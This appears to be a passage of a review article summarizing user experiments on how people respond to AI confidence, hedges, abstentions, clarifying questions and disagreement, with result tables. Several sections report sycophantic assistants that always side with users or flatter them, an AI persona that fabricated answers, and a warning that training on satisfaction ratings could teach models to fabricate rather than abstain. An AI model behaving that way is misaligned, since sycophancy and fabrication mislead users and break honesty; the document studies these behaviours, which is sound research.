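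| 5 | 4.0 cents | 5.3 cents | 90% |
| 7 | 3.7 cents | 5.5 cents | 86% |
| 9 | 2.9 cents | 5.8 cents | 84% |

Seeing three mistakes significantly changed people's bets, but seeing one did not. People who had seen five could judge the AI almost as well by the end as those who had seen none, yet they bet 1.5 cents less. Since they were betting on their own judgments, the lower bets suggest they had relearned how to read the AI's confidence but were less willing to act on it.

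The distrust also spread from one subject to the other. When the confident mistakes occurred only in mathematics or only in trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents in the affected subject and by 0.53 cents in the other. A chatbot that gives confident wrong answers about one topic may therefore lose some trust on topics it handles well. Dhuliawala and colleagues caution that people who use an assistant occasionally, instead of 60 times in a row, may react less strongly.

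### Whether users learn to correct for a biased AI

Later experiments tested AI systems whose confidence was consistently too high or too low. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants answered first, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then switch. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence varied by group and was 60%, 70% or 80%. In the first experiment, 126 people did ten practice tasks without feedback and then 30 more.

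| AI's average confidence | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right | Switched when it was wrong | Gain over first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 16.7% | 29.6% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 27.0% | 28.2% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 26.8% | 41.3% | 7.2 points |

People using an overconfident AI adopted more wrong answers but no more right ones, while those using an underconfident AI adopted fewer right answers but no fewer wrong ones. Either bias therefore cut the benefit of the AI by about 40%. Only 26% of participants with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident one identified the problem.

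In the second experiment, another 126 people learned at the start whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or accurate about its confidence, and they got feedback on the ten practice tasks. About three quarters of those with a biased AI now recognized the bias, but they still did not gain significantly more from its advice. People warned about the overconfident AI switched to fewer of its wrong answers (31.6%) but also to fewer of its right ones (19.6%). Even people who knew their AI was better than it claimed trusted its predictions less than the uninformed group did (4.4 compared with 5.0 on a seven-point scale), apparently because they took its poor self-assessment as a sign of low ability.

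In an experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues (*As Confidence Aligns*, 2025), participants' confidence in their own judgments moved toward the AI's and could stay there after they stopped working with it. Immediate feedback on whether their decisions were right weakened the effect.

With more feedback, people can learn to correct for a steady bias in an AI's confidence. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people use only an AI's confidence to predict whether its answer was right, with feedback after each of 50 trials. The cover task was to say which color had the most dots in a one-second animation, but each color had the same number of dots, so participants had to rely on the confidence score.

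| AI's confidence | Correct predictions, trials 1–10 | Correct predictions, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Participants with a consistently overconfident or underconfident AI eventually did as well as those with an unbiased one. Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of participants failed to meet the researchers' criterion for learning, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups.

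Li and Steyvers describe the learning with an equation in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability *p* are log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)):

log-odds that the user thinks the AI is right = *b* + *w* × log-odds of the AI's stated confidence

Here *b* is the user's general trust in the AI, and *w* is how strongly the user responds to the AI's stated confidence. With the overconfident AI, average *b* fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while *w* rose from roughly 0.55 to 2.8. Users therefore became more skeptical of moderate confidence but still trusted high confidence. At the starting averages, a user would take a stated confidence of 60% to mean a 70% chance of being right. At the final averages, the user would take 60% to mean a 32% chance and 80% to mean an 88% chance.

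These results are consistent with the lasting damage in the betting game if people cope better with a steady bias than with a signal whose pattern suddenly changes. They may also explain why ten practice tasks were not enough in the photograph experiment, although people there also had to weigh their own judgments against the AI's.

Ordinary chatbot users have a harder task than these learners. The AI's confidence in this experiment separated right from wrong answers so well that an ideal observer could have made 97% of the predictions correctly, far more than would be possible with the hedges that Sadi and colleagues measured. The learners also got immediate feedback, and the meaning of each score never changed. In contrast, Liu and Cohan found that the confidence behind a model's "perhaps" varies from one set of questions to another. Users can learn from experience to adjust for a consistent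 exaggeration, but not to get information from hedges that don't contain it.

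## Experiments on systems that decline to answer or ask a question first

When a system declines to answer, users can't over-rely on its answer, as they can when it hedges, but they lose any answer that would have been right, and this loss can be large. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which one version of Llama 3.1 had the lowest rate of fabricated answers when it did answer, but declined to answer 57% of the answerable questions.

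### Satisfaction with getting no answer

Nahar and colleagues showed 599 adults in the United States 18 general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, each with a prewritten reply. One group saw nine correct answers and nine fabricated ones. Two groups each saw two abstentions, which the researchers call refusals, and two others each saw four. The remaining replies were half correct and half fabricated. An abstention read "I'm unable to answer that question." One group in each pair also saw a reason, either a lack of relevant information or a conflict in the information found.

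Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5. In all four groups that saw abstentions, correct answers scored highest, followed by fabricated answers and then abstentions. Definite answers, correct and fabricated combined, scored about 1.94 points higher than abstentions, while correct answers scored only about 0.75 points higher than fabricated ones. In the group that saw no abstentions, the average was 3.38, which implies roughly 3.75 for correct answers and 3.0 for fabricated ones.

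Participants found the fabricated answers more satisfying than no answer, even though they rated them about 0.8 points less accurate than the correct ones, also on a five-point scale.

Giving a reason helped only when abstentions were rare.

| Abstentions | Satisfaction, no reason given | Satisfaction, reason given | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 18 replies | 1.23 | 1.91 | Yes |
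| 4 of 18 replies | 1.24 | 1.41 | No |

Frequent abstentions may have made the system look incapable whatever excuse it gave. Repetition could also have contributed, because people who saw four abstentions read each of the two stock reasons twice. The researchers had assigned these reasons, so neither described what had happened inside the model. A false excuse can therefore win some goodwill if the system uses it infrequently.

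Even when the assistant gave a reason for abstaining, users rated a rare abstention about one point lower than a fabricated answer. A developer seeking higher ratings would therefore let the assistant guess, even when the guess was certain to be wrong. Nahar and colleagues warn that training a model on such ratings could teach it to fabricate answers rather than abstain.

The ratings probably exaggerate how much people would prefer a false answer to an abstention in ordinary use. Participants rated how satisfied they were "with the AI's answer," and an abstention gave them no answer to be satisfied with. They had not chosen the questions, and they lost nothing by believing a fabrication. Someone who had acted on false advice about a medicine might later rate "I'm unable to answer" higher. The ratings also don't measure how false answers affect what people believe. In another experiment that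 Nahar and colleagues cite, an AI persona made up answers to 52% of unanswerable questions, and users accepted more than half of those answers.

Despite the irritation, the five groups' overall ratings of the system did not differ significantly. Participants gave these ratings at the end, on 13 items covering warmth, competence, trust, usefulness and their intention to use it.

People with a strong *need for cognitive closure*, a preference for definite answers and a dislike of ambiguity, were an exception. Those one standard deviation above the average on this trait rated the system that always answered 0.41 points higher than the systems that sometimes abstained. They were also worse at spotting fabrications, rating correct answers 0.72 points more accurate than fabricated ones, compared with 0.93 points for people one standard deviation below the average. The users most likely to dislike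 an assistant that abstains may therefore be the ones who most need it to do so.

### Whether abstaining makes the other answers more believable

Nahar and colleagues found no sign that users trust an assistant's other answers more when it sometimes abstains, as they should if they took abstention to mean that it answers only when it has good grounds. Participants judged the definite answers equally accurate whether the system never abstained, abstained twice or abstained four times (F(4, 594) = 0.42, p = 0.79). Abstentions also didn't make them think the system was more confident in those answers.

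However, participants would have been wrong to give the system more credit. The researchers placed the abstentions without regard to which answers were false, so half of the definite answers were fabrications in every group (9 of 18, 8 of 16 or 7 of 14). Anyone who noticed a few of them had direct evidence that the system was not being careful. The result shows that abstaining does not improve people's opinion of a system that is visibly unreliable when it does answer. People might still think better of a system that abstained instead of making mistakes.

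*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using an AI whose advice was always sound. Its 455 participants made eight personal-finance decisions, such as how to invest $5,000 for three to five years. Each decision had four or five options, two of them good and the others clearly worse. Participants chose an option, read the AI's advice and could then switch, but they never learned whether they had chosen well.

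The AI gave one group advice every time. For the other group, it displayed "No advice available." on two randomly chosen decisions from the third to the sixth. On the last two decisions, participants in both groups got a recommendation for a good option other than the one they had chosen, and the researchers counted how often they switched to it.

The instructions told the second group that the AI would advise only when its advice would be highly valuable, and described that advice as "high-confidence, high-value input." Even so, the group's average confidence in the AI's advice on the last two decisions was 68 out of 100, compared with 71 in the group that received constant advice, and the researchers' tests found no significant effect.

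This is better evidence against a signaling benefit than the result from Nahar and colleagues, because there were no bad answers to lower participants' opinion of the AI. But participants saw only two abstentions and had no way to check whether the AI was selective. The experiments on human witnesses and advisers suggest that people give credit for admitted doubt once they can compare it with the facts, which participants couldn't do in either of these experiments.

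### What happens to later advice

Abstention changed how often people followed the AI afterwards, and the effect depended on how they rated their own ability. Wolczynski and colleagues asked participants how well statements such as "I am able to recognize a good financial investment" described them, and counted the 30% who rated themselves highest as experts. These experts were confident members of the public, not necessarily professionals.

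| Switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect of abstention differed significantly between experts and non-experts, as the researchers had predicted in their preregistration. The drop among non-experts was not significant on its own. Participants overall switched about 64% of the time whether or not the AI had abstained, so a company that looked only at the average would have seen no effect.

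People's responses to abstention varied with how competent they believed they were. When the researchers grouped people by how well they had chosen before seeing advice, the groups did not respond differently. The difference between experts and the others was larger under stricter definitions of an expert, but smaller and no longer significant under looser definitions that counted 174 or 219 people as experts.

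Abstention seems mainly to have kept experts from becoming less willing to take the AI's advice, rather than making them more willing. Wolczynski and colleagues looked at decisions on which experts had first chosen a poor option. Early on, experts who received constant advice and those whose AI sometimes abstained took the advice at similar rates (56.7% and 60.6%). Later, the rate fell to 41.4% with constant advice and rose slightly, to 67.2%, with abstention. These percentages come from only 182 decisions, and the fall was not quite statistically significant.

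The next table gives the share of final choices that were good, as a measure of whether participants benefited. The last column combines the six decisions.

| | Decisions 3–6 | Decisions 7–8 | Decisions 3–8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, AI always advised | 85% | 78% | 83% |
| Experts, AI sometimes abstained | 82% | 87% | 84% |
| Others, AI always advised | 93% | 90% | 92% |
| Others, AI sometimes abstained | 84% | 85% | 84% |

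Experts lost a little while the AI was abstaining but regained it afterwards, whereas everyone else lost nine points and did not recover them. Some of the experts' later advantage came from better first choices (71% were good, compared with 65% for the others), but the researchers still found a significant difference between the groups after adjusting for this. They call the analysis exploratory.

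The experiment was bound to make abstention look harmful, because the advice that participants missed was always good. Wolczynski and colleagues designed it this way to isolate the reaction to abstention itself, but this ruled out abstention's main practical advantage, which is that a real assistant would try to withhold its bad advice. For the less confident majority, such an assistant would have to avoid enough errors to make up for the good advice it also withheld.

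### Less effort or less contradiction

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the experts' behavior to *cognitive burden*, the effort of weighing advice against one's own judgment. When the system abstains, people who already have a firm view don't have to work out what to do with a recommendation that conflicts with it. Abstention saves no effort for people without a firm view, who find the decision itself hard and lose the system's help.

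Participants' reports fit this account. At the end, they rated three statements, such as "It was difficult to assess when to rely on the AI," from 1 to 5. Experts reported an average burden of 2.64 when the AI always gave advice and 2.14 when it sometimes abstained. The other participants averaged 2.81 in both cases.

The evidence that lower burden led to greater acceptance is much weaker. The researchers estimate that the reduction in burden produced about 2.3 of the 15.1 percentage points by which experts' acceptance differed. They still write that burden explains the effect, partly because they found almost no direct effect of abstention once they included burden in their model. But they estimated a single direct effect for experts and everyone else together, so a rise in one group and a fall in the other would largely cancel out, whatever caused them. Participants also rated the burden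 after making all their decisions, so those who had ignored the advice may have called it demanding in hindsight.

A simpler explanation is that the abstaining AI contradicted people less. On the two decisions where it gave one group no advice, the other group was advised to switch to a different good option, even if they had already chosen a good one. Over the first six decisions, people with constant advice received an average of 3.05 recommendations to change their answer, compared with 1.02 for people whose AI abstained. A confident person who has chosen well might reasonably stop paying attention to repeated advice to choose something else.

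The researchers rejected this explanation because, among the 55 experts who received constant advice, those who had met more disagreement were no less likely to accept the AI's later recommendations. If anything, acceptance had fallen further among those who had met less disagreement.

These checks are inconclusive because every expert with constant advice received the same two extra recommendations to switch. The number of disagreements varied only because some experts made more poor choices on the remaining four decisions, where the AI had good reason to correct them. The analysis therefore compares experts who made more mistakes with those who made fewer. It can't show the effect of needless contradiction, because everyone in that group received it.

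The estimate is also imprecise. Each additional disagreement changed the log-odds of acceptance by −0.017, with a standard error of 0.263 and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.53 to 0.50. The difference between 38.2% and 53.3% is 0.61 in log-odds. Two extra disagreements would produce all of that difference if each had an effect of −0.30, which is well inside the interval.

Adding a third group could distinguish between the explanations. In that group, the AI would confirm a good first choice on the two critical decisions instead of abstaining or recommending another option. If experts remained receptive, the problem would be needless contradiction, which a developer could fix without withholding advice. If they still lost interest, the amount of advice would be the more likely cause.

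### Leaving out only the doubtful part

An assistant that doubts one detail of a long answer doesn't have to withhold the rest. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, compared ways of handling such details with 148 participants, who read AI-written biographical answers and then answered questions. One version of each answer was unmarked. The others treated a doubtful detail, such as the end of "He studied architecture before moving to Paris in 1950," in four ways:

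- an orange highlight on the doubtful words
- a blue highlight on the reliable words
- removal, which left "He studied architecture [..]"
- vaguer wording, as in "before moving to another country in the 1950s"

People trusted the AI more when it removed the doubtful details or made them vague than when it left them in, with or without highlights. They did not rate the edited answers as lower in quality or less transparent, even though they saw less of what the AI had originally written. An earlier experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, which Do and Geyer cite, suggests one reason. Highlights on possible errors confused participants, who felt that an AI should not display text it considered doubtful.

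People may have trusted the versions with removed or vague details more because those versions contained fewer false statements, so the result isn't enough to conclude that users trust an AI less when it shows doubt. To isolate the effect of showing doubt, an experiment would have to remove or highlight details that were equally likely to be true.

The placement was also better than most assistants could manage, because human annotators had decided which details were false and the researchers had reviewed and corrected the vague versions by hand. An assistant relying on automatic estimates would delete some true details, such as a correct date that users could have looked up and confirmed if it had been highlighted instead.

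Marking a hidden detail with "[..]" is more candid than replacing it with vaguer wording. The mark shows that something is missing, and most of the six people whom Do and Geyer interviewed beforehand wanted such a mark. The vague version gives no sign that the AI had a more specific claim or doubted it. It claims less and is more likely to be right, but it doesn't sound unsure. The same is true of the ranges that made people more likely to follow advice in the experiments by Gaertig and Simmons.

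A system that declines to answer a question at all can also offer something else instead. Do and Geyer describe an experiment by Wester and colleagues on refusals in general, in which replies such as "While I can't provide specifics on A, I can discuss B" left users less frustrated and more satisfied than a bare refusal did.

### Asking before answering

When an assistant is unsure because the user has left something out, it can ask a *clarifying question*, which shows that it lacks information without denying the user an answer. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is That Clear?* with 180 people and everyday tasks such as choosing an apartment, planning a trip or buying a smart lock. Half of the participants got a plan immediately. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves, and then got a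 plan based on their answers.

Each participant saw three plans, two of which broke one of the task's stated requirements. For example, a plan might rely on a lock that took two weeks to arrive when the task required installation within one week. Participants could accept a plan unchanged or ask for changes. All the differences in the table are statistically significant.

| | No questions | Questions first |
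|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Assistant understood what mattered (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Time spent reading a plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Unlike abstentions, the questions left people more satisfied, and only 17% agreed that answering them took extra effort. Of those who answered questions, 81% agreed that being asked had made them trust the final response more. But their trust was no higher than in the group without questions, which suggests that people can misjudge what has influenced them.

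The questions also made people less careful. Acceptance rose by 15 points for correct plans and 13 points for faulty ones, so participants relied on the assistant more without getting better at telling good plans from bad. Part of the rise for correct plans was justified, because those plans now suited the participants. Requests for changes based on personal preference fell from 19% of plans to 11%.

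The extra acceptance of faulty plans has no such justification, and it was concentrated on the topics the assistant had asked about. When the broken requirement concerned one of those topics, people accepted the plan 60% of the time and pointed out the fault 23% of the time. When it concerned a topic that had not come up, the figures were 43% and 37%. Someone who had chosen to install the lock themselves, and saw that the plan respected this, may have felt that installation was settled and missed the late delivery. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the exchange may have made the topic feel closed, or that the personalized text may have seemed carefully thought through, but their experiment could not separate these explanations.

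The experiment didn't test how people respond to admitted uncertainty, because the assistant asked what they wanted but never said that it didn't know something or expressed doubt in its plans. Clarifying questions are useful when the assistant is unsure what the user wants or when a detail is missing, such as which tribe "this chief" led in the incomplete questions that Sadi and colleagues used. If the assistant is unsure of a drug's maximum dose, the user can't supply the answer, so the assistant still has to hedge, abstain or guess.

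## Whether users approve of an assistant that disagrees with them

To study how users feel when an assistant tells them they are wrong, researchers usually compare an assistant that agrees with users to one that challenges them. Users tend to rate the agreeable assistant higher, but the two often differ in tone as well as substance, and few of the experiments involve errors that anyone could check.

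### What people say they want

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Coelho and Hale, 2026) analyzed what respondents to an international survey wrote about how AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of respondents, and requests for AI to "admit when it's uncertain" were also quite common. But respondents had different ideas of truth. Some wanted AI to share knowledge even if it was unpopular, while others asked it to consider people's feelings, which could conflict with a blunt correction.

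People also say they want information from AI more than comfort. In the first of five studies in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 228 people described a personal situation on which they wanted advice, then rated how important several kinds of support would be, either from an AI or from someone close to them. They valued practical advice and new perspectives about equally from both, but considered emotional support and validation much less important from an AI, by 0.77 and 0.64 standard deviations.

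These answers suggest people would prefer an informative assistant to a flattering one. But people who believe they are right may expect a truthful assistant to agree with them, so wanting the truth in general doesn't mean they will welcome a correction.

### Lower ratings for an assistant that held its ground

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The default version had no added instructions. They told the "objective" version to put accuracy ahead of agreement and to keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. They told the mildly sycophantic version to affirm the user before gently raising any concerns, and the strongly sycophantic version never to say that the user was wrong.

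Before involving any participants, the researchers ran the four versions through published tests, including MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions with no user opinion attached, and TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. In the TruthfulQA test, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answer and argued for a different one.

In the main experiment, 200 people in the United States each discussed three policy proposals with one of the versions. The proposals were stronger content moderation on social media, a standard four-day workweek and a ban on single-use plastics. After each discussion, participants rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that the assistant had treated their viewpoint respectfully, that they trusted its information and reasoning, and that they were satisfied.

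| | Objective | Default | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on neutral questions | 53% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| Final accuracy after repeated challenges | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Respect, compared with the objective version | – | +0.78 | +0.71 | +0.81 |
| Satisfaction, compared with the objective version | – | +0.64 | +0.47 | +0.52 |

After adjusting for the topic and participants' initial views, Naveed and Fain found that the differences in respect and satisfaction were all significant. Satisfaction averaged 3.76 with the objective version and 4.41 with the default, and trust averaged 3.73 and 4.26. People liked the other versions more, but they did not dislike the objective one, which they rated above the midpoint of 3.

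Making the default model more sycophantic did not measurably increase users' approval. The strongly sycophantic version scored 0.03 points higher than the default on respect and 0.12 points lower on satisfaction, and neither difference was significant. The default was already very agreeable, choosing the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time on three sets of opinion questions, where a neutral model would average 50%. With only about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed a small gain, but it gives no reason to think more sycophancy would make this model more popular.

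Naveed and Fain call the mismatch between the two kinds of results an accuracy–approval gap, but they measured accuracy and approval in different tasks. The objective version was more accurate only when a user pressed it to change its answer, and the people who rated it were discussing policies, where answers couldn't be scored as right or wrong. No participant saw the objective version get a fact right that another version got wrong. As the researchers point out, the ratings therefore don't show that people knowingly prefer false answers.

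Their second experiment used a task where the objective version's feedback was more likely to be useful. Another 198 people drafted two emails, one to a store that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbors. They revised each email after at least two rounds of feedback from one of the four versions. A separate language model scored the drafts from 0 to 5, with no information about which version had given the feedback.

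Drafts improved by an average of 0.34 points with the objective version, 0.29 with the default, 0.32 with the mildly sycophantic version and 0.24 with the strongly sycophantic one. Final quality did not differ significantly between versions, although people who used the objective version added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 7 for the mildly sycophantic version. The email task may have been too easy to reveal a difference, since 64% of participants rated their English as advanced. Naveed and Fain report approval ratings only for the policy discussions, so the email task doesn't show whether people appreciate criticism more when they can use it.

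### Disagreement about users' own conduct

People may find it harder to be told that they have behaved badly than that they are wrong about a subject such as plastics. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. Two of the experiments had already appeared in their 2025 preprint of the same title.

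In the first experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes, such as a conflict over household responsibilities. The disputes came from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the storyteller was in the wrong. Users had blamed the storyteller in all four, but GPT-4o had not. Participants read a reply that either defended their behavior or said they were in the wrong. In the second, 801 people read similar replies, all generated by an AI, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model based on GPT-4o, over eight rounds.

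The researchers measured two kinds of trust. *Performance trust* averaged ratings of whether the assistant was dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous. *Moral trust* averaged ratings of whether it was moral, truthful, considerate and genuine, and whether it had integrity and goodwill. They also asked about the quality of the replies and how likely participants were to use the assistant again for similar questions.

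| Advantage of the assistant that took the user's side | Imagined conflict | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of replies | 9% | 9% |
| Performance trust | 6% | 8% |
| Moral trust | 6% | 9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | 13% | 13% |

The moral trust result is the most relevant to whether users take candor as a sign of honesty. People rated the assistant that told them they were wrong lower on integrity and truthfulness. Participants often described the sycophantic assistant as "objective," "fair" or "honest." According to the preprint by Cheng and colleagues, they mentioned objectivity about as often when the assistant sided with them as when it did not. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, by contrast, people rated an AI that hedged as slightly more truthful, although the difference may have been due to chance.

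In the second experiment, agreement raised people's willingness to return to the adviser by 0.96 points on a seven-point scale, while telling them that the adviser was human raised it by 0.67.

But the disagreeing assistant was not always candid. In the live chat, the researchers told one version of the model to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable." The second version therefore condemned participants whatever they had done. The researchers had asked for conflicts resembling ambiguous situations, so some participants had probably behaved well and may have rated the assistant lower because its judgment was bad.

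The 13% difference is therefore between an assistant that always approved and one that always disapproved. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version because they had found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Without one, we can't tell how much of the difference came from people liking approval and how much from disliking disapproval. The return figure also reflects only what people said they would do, since nobody had the chance to come back.

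### Choosing among three assistants

The last study by Ibrahim and colleagues did include a neutral assistant, and it asked participants to choose among the assistants instead of rating them. Five hundred people described a personal situation and discussed it briefly with three versions of GPT-4o, labeled Models A, B and C in random order. One version affirmed the user's views, another presented several perspectives without taking sides, and the third questioned the user's views and offered counterarguments. Participants then picked their favorite for a longer conversation.

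The sycophantic version was preferred by 54.6% of participants. The published test statistic implies that 25.0% and 20.4% preferred the other two versions. Neither the order in which participants tried the versions nor the topic they discussed significantly affected their preference.

People who chose the sycophantic version were more likely than the others to say that their choice understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging version to say that it was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging version more often said that it gave the most objective advice. Some users therefore valued being challenged, and nearly half of the participants chose something other than the sycophantic version.

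The choice also seems to conflict with the first study, where people said they wanted validation from friends and family and information from AI. One explanation is that each version gave them roughly the information they expected, so they chose based on how understood they felt. In another of the studies, with 391 people, the sycophantic and neutral assistants scored about the same on information, but the sycophantic one scored 0.73 standard deviations higher on validation and 0.54 higher on emotional support.

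A three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, with 1,364 participants, suggests that people do not tire of constant affirmation over repeated conversations. The choice study could not test this because each of its conversations had only three turns. Most participants in the experiment had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, and the rest used no AI. People with the sycophantic assistant consistently felt more understood and found the conversations more helpful. The feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks, even though the assistant had no memory of earlier conversations.

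This experiment also offers rare evidence on whether people return to an assistant that challenges them. About 84% of participants who had an AI completed all 12 conversations, and the dropout rate did not differ significantly between the three assistants. But participants were paid, including a $10 bonus for finishing, so most would probably have continued even with an assistant they disliked.

The researchers designed the conversation topics around questionable actions, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. This makes the preference for affirmation more worrying. But the topics were personal decisions, and a user who asks whether a medicine is safe has more to lose from an assistant that simply agrees.

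### When agreement lowers trust

Users can come to disapprove of an agreeable assistant when they want it to check a fact. In *Flattering to Deceive*, Carro (2024) had 100 people answer three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. They gave an initial answer, consulted an assistant and then gave a final answer. Half used standard ChatGPT, and half used a customized version that agreed with whatever they had said. Everyone had to use the assistant for the first question but could skip it for the other two.

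Of the 50 people with standard ChatGPT, 47 (94%) used it and followed its answers on all three questions, compared with 29 (58%) of those with the sycophantic version. Reported trust in standard ChatGPT rose during the task. Trust in the sycophantic version fell, although its ratings changed by less than one point on every item of the five-point questionnaire.

Carro also told half of each group the correct answer after each question, to see whether people objected to the sycophancy itself or to the errors it caused. Reported trust in the sycophantic version fell significantly only among people who learned the correct answers. Even so, of 16 people who never learned them and had followed the assistant throughout, 15 said that its answers were not reliable or accurate, and 12 said this was because it tended to agree with them.

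The experiment is weaker evidence about behavior than the gap between 94% and 58% suggests. An assistant that repeats the user's first answer adds nothing, so people who skipped it may only have been saving time. Those who did use it would usually have given the same final answer without it. Carro also excluded 70 of 170 participants, some because the customized version had given an accurate answer instead of agreeing. That could happen only in the sycophantic group, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable. Carro also acknowledges that the flattery was highly exaggerated.

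Even so, the contrast with the studies of personal conflicts makes sense. Carro's participants had made a guess and wanted to know whether it was right, and an assistant that always agrees can't help with that. Participants in the studies by Cheng and colleagues were hearing a judgment of their own behavior, supported by plausible reasons, and had no correct answer to check it against. The agreeable assistants were also compared with different alternatives. Standard ChatGPT could confirm right answers and correct wrong ones, while the disapproving model in the live chat found fault with everyone.

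Flattery can also seem insincere on matters of opinion. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) describes an experiment that varied agreement and praise independently. In it, 224 people in the United States chatted about self-driving cars with one of four versions of GPT-4o. Every version began with a balanced overview and asked for the participant's opinion. Two versions then adopted that opinion and argued only for it, while the other two kept presenting both sides. One version in each pair also praised the user, with phrases such as "That's an excellent point!"

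Participants later rated how authentic the assistant was, based on whether it had seemed artificial, insincere or eager to please. When the assistant didn't praise them, they rated the version that adopted their opinion as more authentic than the balanced one (4.09 compared with 3.71 on a seven-point scale). When it did praise them, they rated the version that adopted their opinion as less authentic (3.55 compared with 4.03). People may take agreement alone as a sincere opinion but see agreement combined with compliments as an attempt to please, as in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew for excessive flattery.

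The evidence for this pattern was only moderately strong (p = 0.033), and participants rated the praising versions as barely more complimentary than the others (4.97 compared with 4.81). The effect on trust was also indirect. Sun and Wang estimated how much the change in authenticity altered trust, and the confidence interval for the effect on trust in the assistant's competence almost reached zero. Other effects favored the flattering assistant. Praise made the assistant seem more like a social presence, which was associated with higher trust, and people felt less irritation and resistance when the assistant agreed with them.

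Both experiments show that users can penalize agreement when they notice that it is automatic, but neither shows that users welcome correction. Sun and Wang compared agreement with a balanced discussion that never told anyone they were wrong. Carro compared it with an ordinary chatbot that could correct people but was also more accurate and flattered them less.

### Whether users object to the disagreement or the tone

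If users dislike how an assistant disagrees with them, a developer could solve the problem by making it more polite. Politeness would help less if they dislike the disagreement itself, and the developer would then have to choose between candor and users' approval.

Naveed and Fain's test can't separate these explanations because the instructions for its four versions differed in many ways. They told the objective version to push back directly, point out flaws without being asked, skip unnecessary praise and keep its replies short. They told the sycophantic versions to be warm and supportive. The largest gap between the objective version and the default was in respect, which suggests that manner mattered, but even polite disagreement may make people feel disrespected.

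The objective version was also instructed to admit uncertainty, with phrases such as "I am not certain, but...", and to say "I don't know" rather than give a confident wrong answer. The instructions therefore combined hedging and abstention with correction. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, a similar first-person hedge made people less willing to keep using the AI. Hedges could explain some of the objective version's lower ratings, if it used them often in the policy discussions.

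Ibrahim and colleagues came closer to isolating agreement by giving all three assistants the same instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style. Participants preferred the sycophantic version, which suggests that people are drawn to agreement itself, though the assistants may still have differed in tone. The researchers used a second step to remove validating language from the neutral assistant's replies, which probably made them sound colder. They also gave the challenging assistant a hidden example of a user asking it to point out contradictions and flaws in their reasoning.

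The first experiment by Cheng and colleagues compares tones most directly. They varied the verdict, such as "you are in the wrong," and wrote each reply in two styles. One was neutral and machine-like, and the other was casual and intimate, like a message from a close friend.

The table shows the results for moral trust beside Sun and Wang's results for authenticity. The moral trust figures are sums of the effects that Cheng and colleagues reported in the preprint, assuming they measured each effect against the neutral reply that disapproved.

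| | Neutral tone, no agreement | Neutral tone, agreement | Warm tone, no agreement | Warm tone, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust, compared with the first column (scale of 0–7) | – | +0.61 | +0.41 | +0.39 |
| Authenticity (scale of 1–7) | 3.71 | 4.09 | 4.03 | 3.55 |

When the assistant's tone was neutral, users placed more moral trust in it and found it more authentic if it agreed with them than if it told them they were wrong. When its tone was warm, agreement made almost no difference to moral trust and made the assistant seem less authentic. This suggests that warmth can make up for much of the trust an assistant loses by disagreeing, and that warmth and agreement together may arouse suspicion.

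The journal version by Cheng and colleagues gives a slightly smaller figure for how much the effect of agreement on moral trust depended on tone (−0.57 instead of −0.63), and its confidence interval reaches almost to zero. After correcting for the number of tests, the researchers found no significant effect of tone on people's willingness to use the assistant again or on any other rating. Users may see a friendly assistant that disagrees with them as well-intentioned and still prefer to return to one that agreed with them.

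The "warm" style also went beyond politeness. It was informal and personal, with phrases such as "I'm here for you," which some users might find intrusive in a correction about tax law. A polite correction could instead acknowledge what the user got right and explain the mistake without implying blame. None of these experiments compared that kind of reply with a blunt one with the same content.

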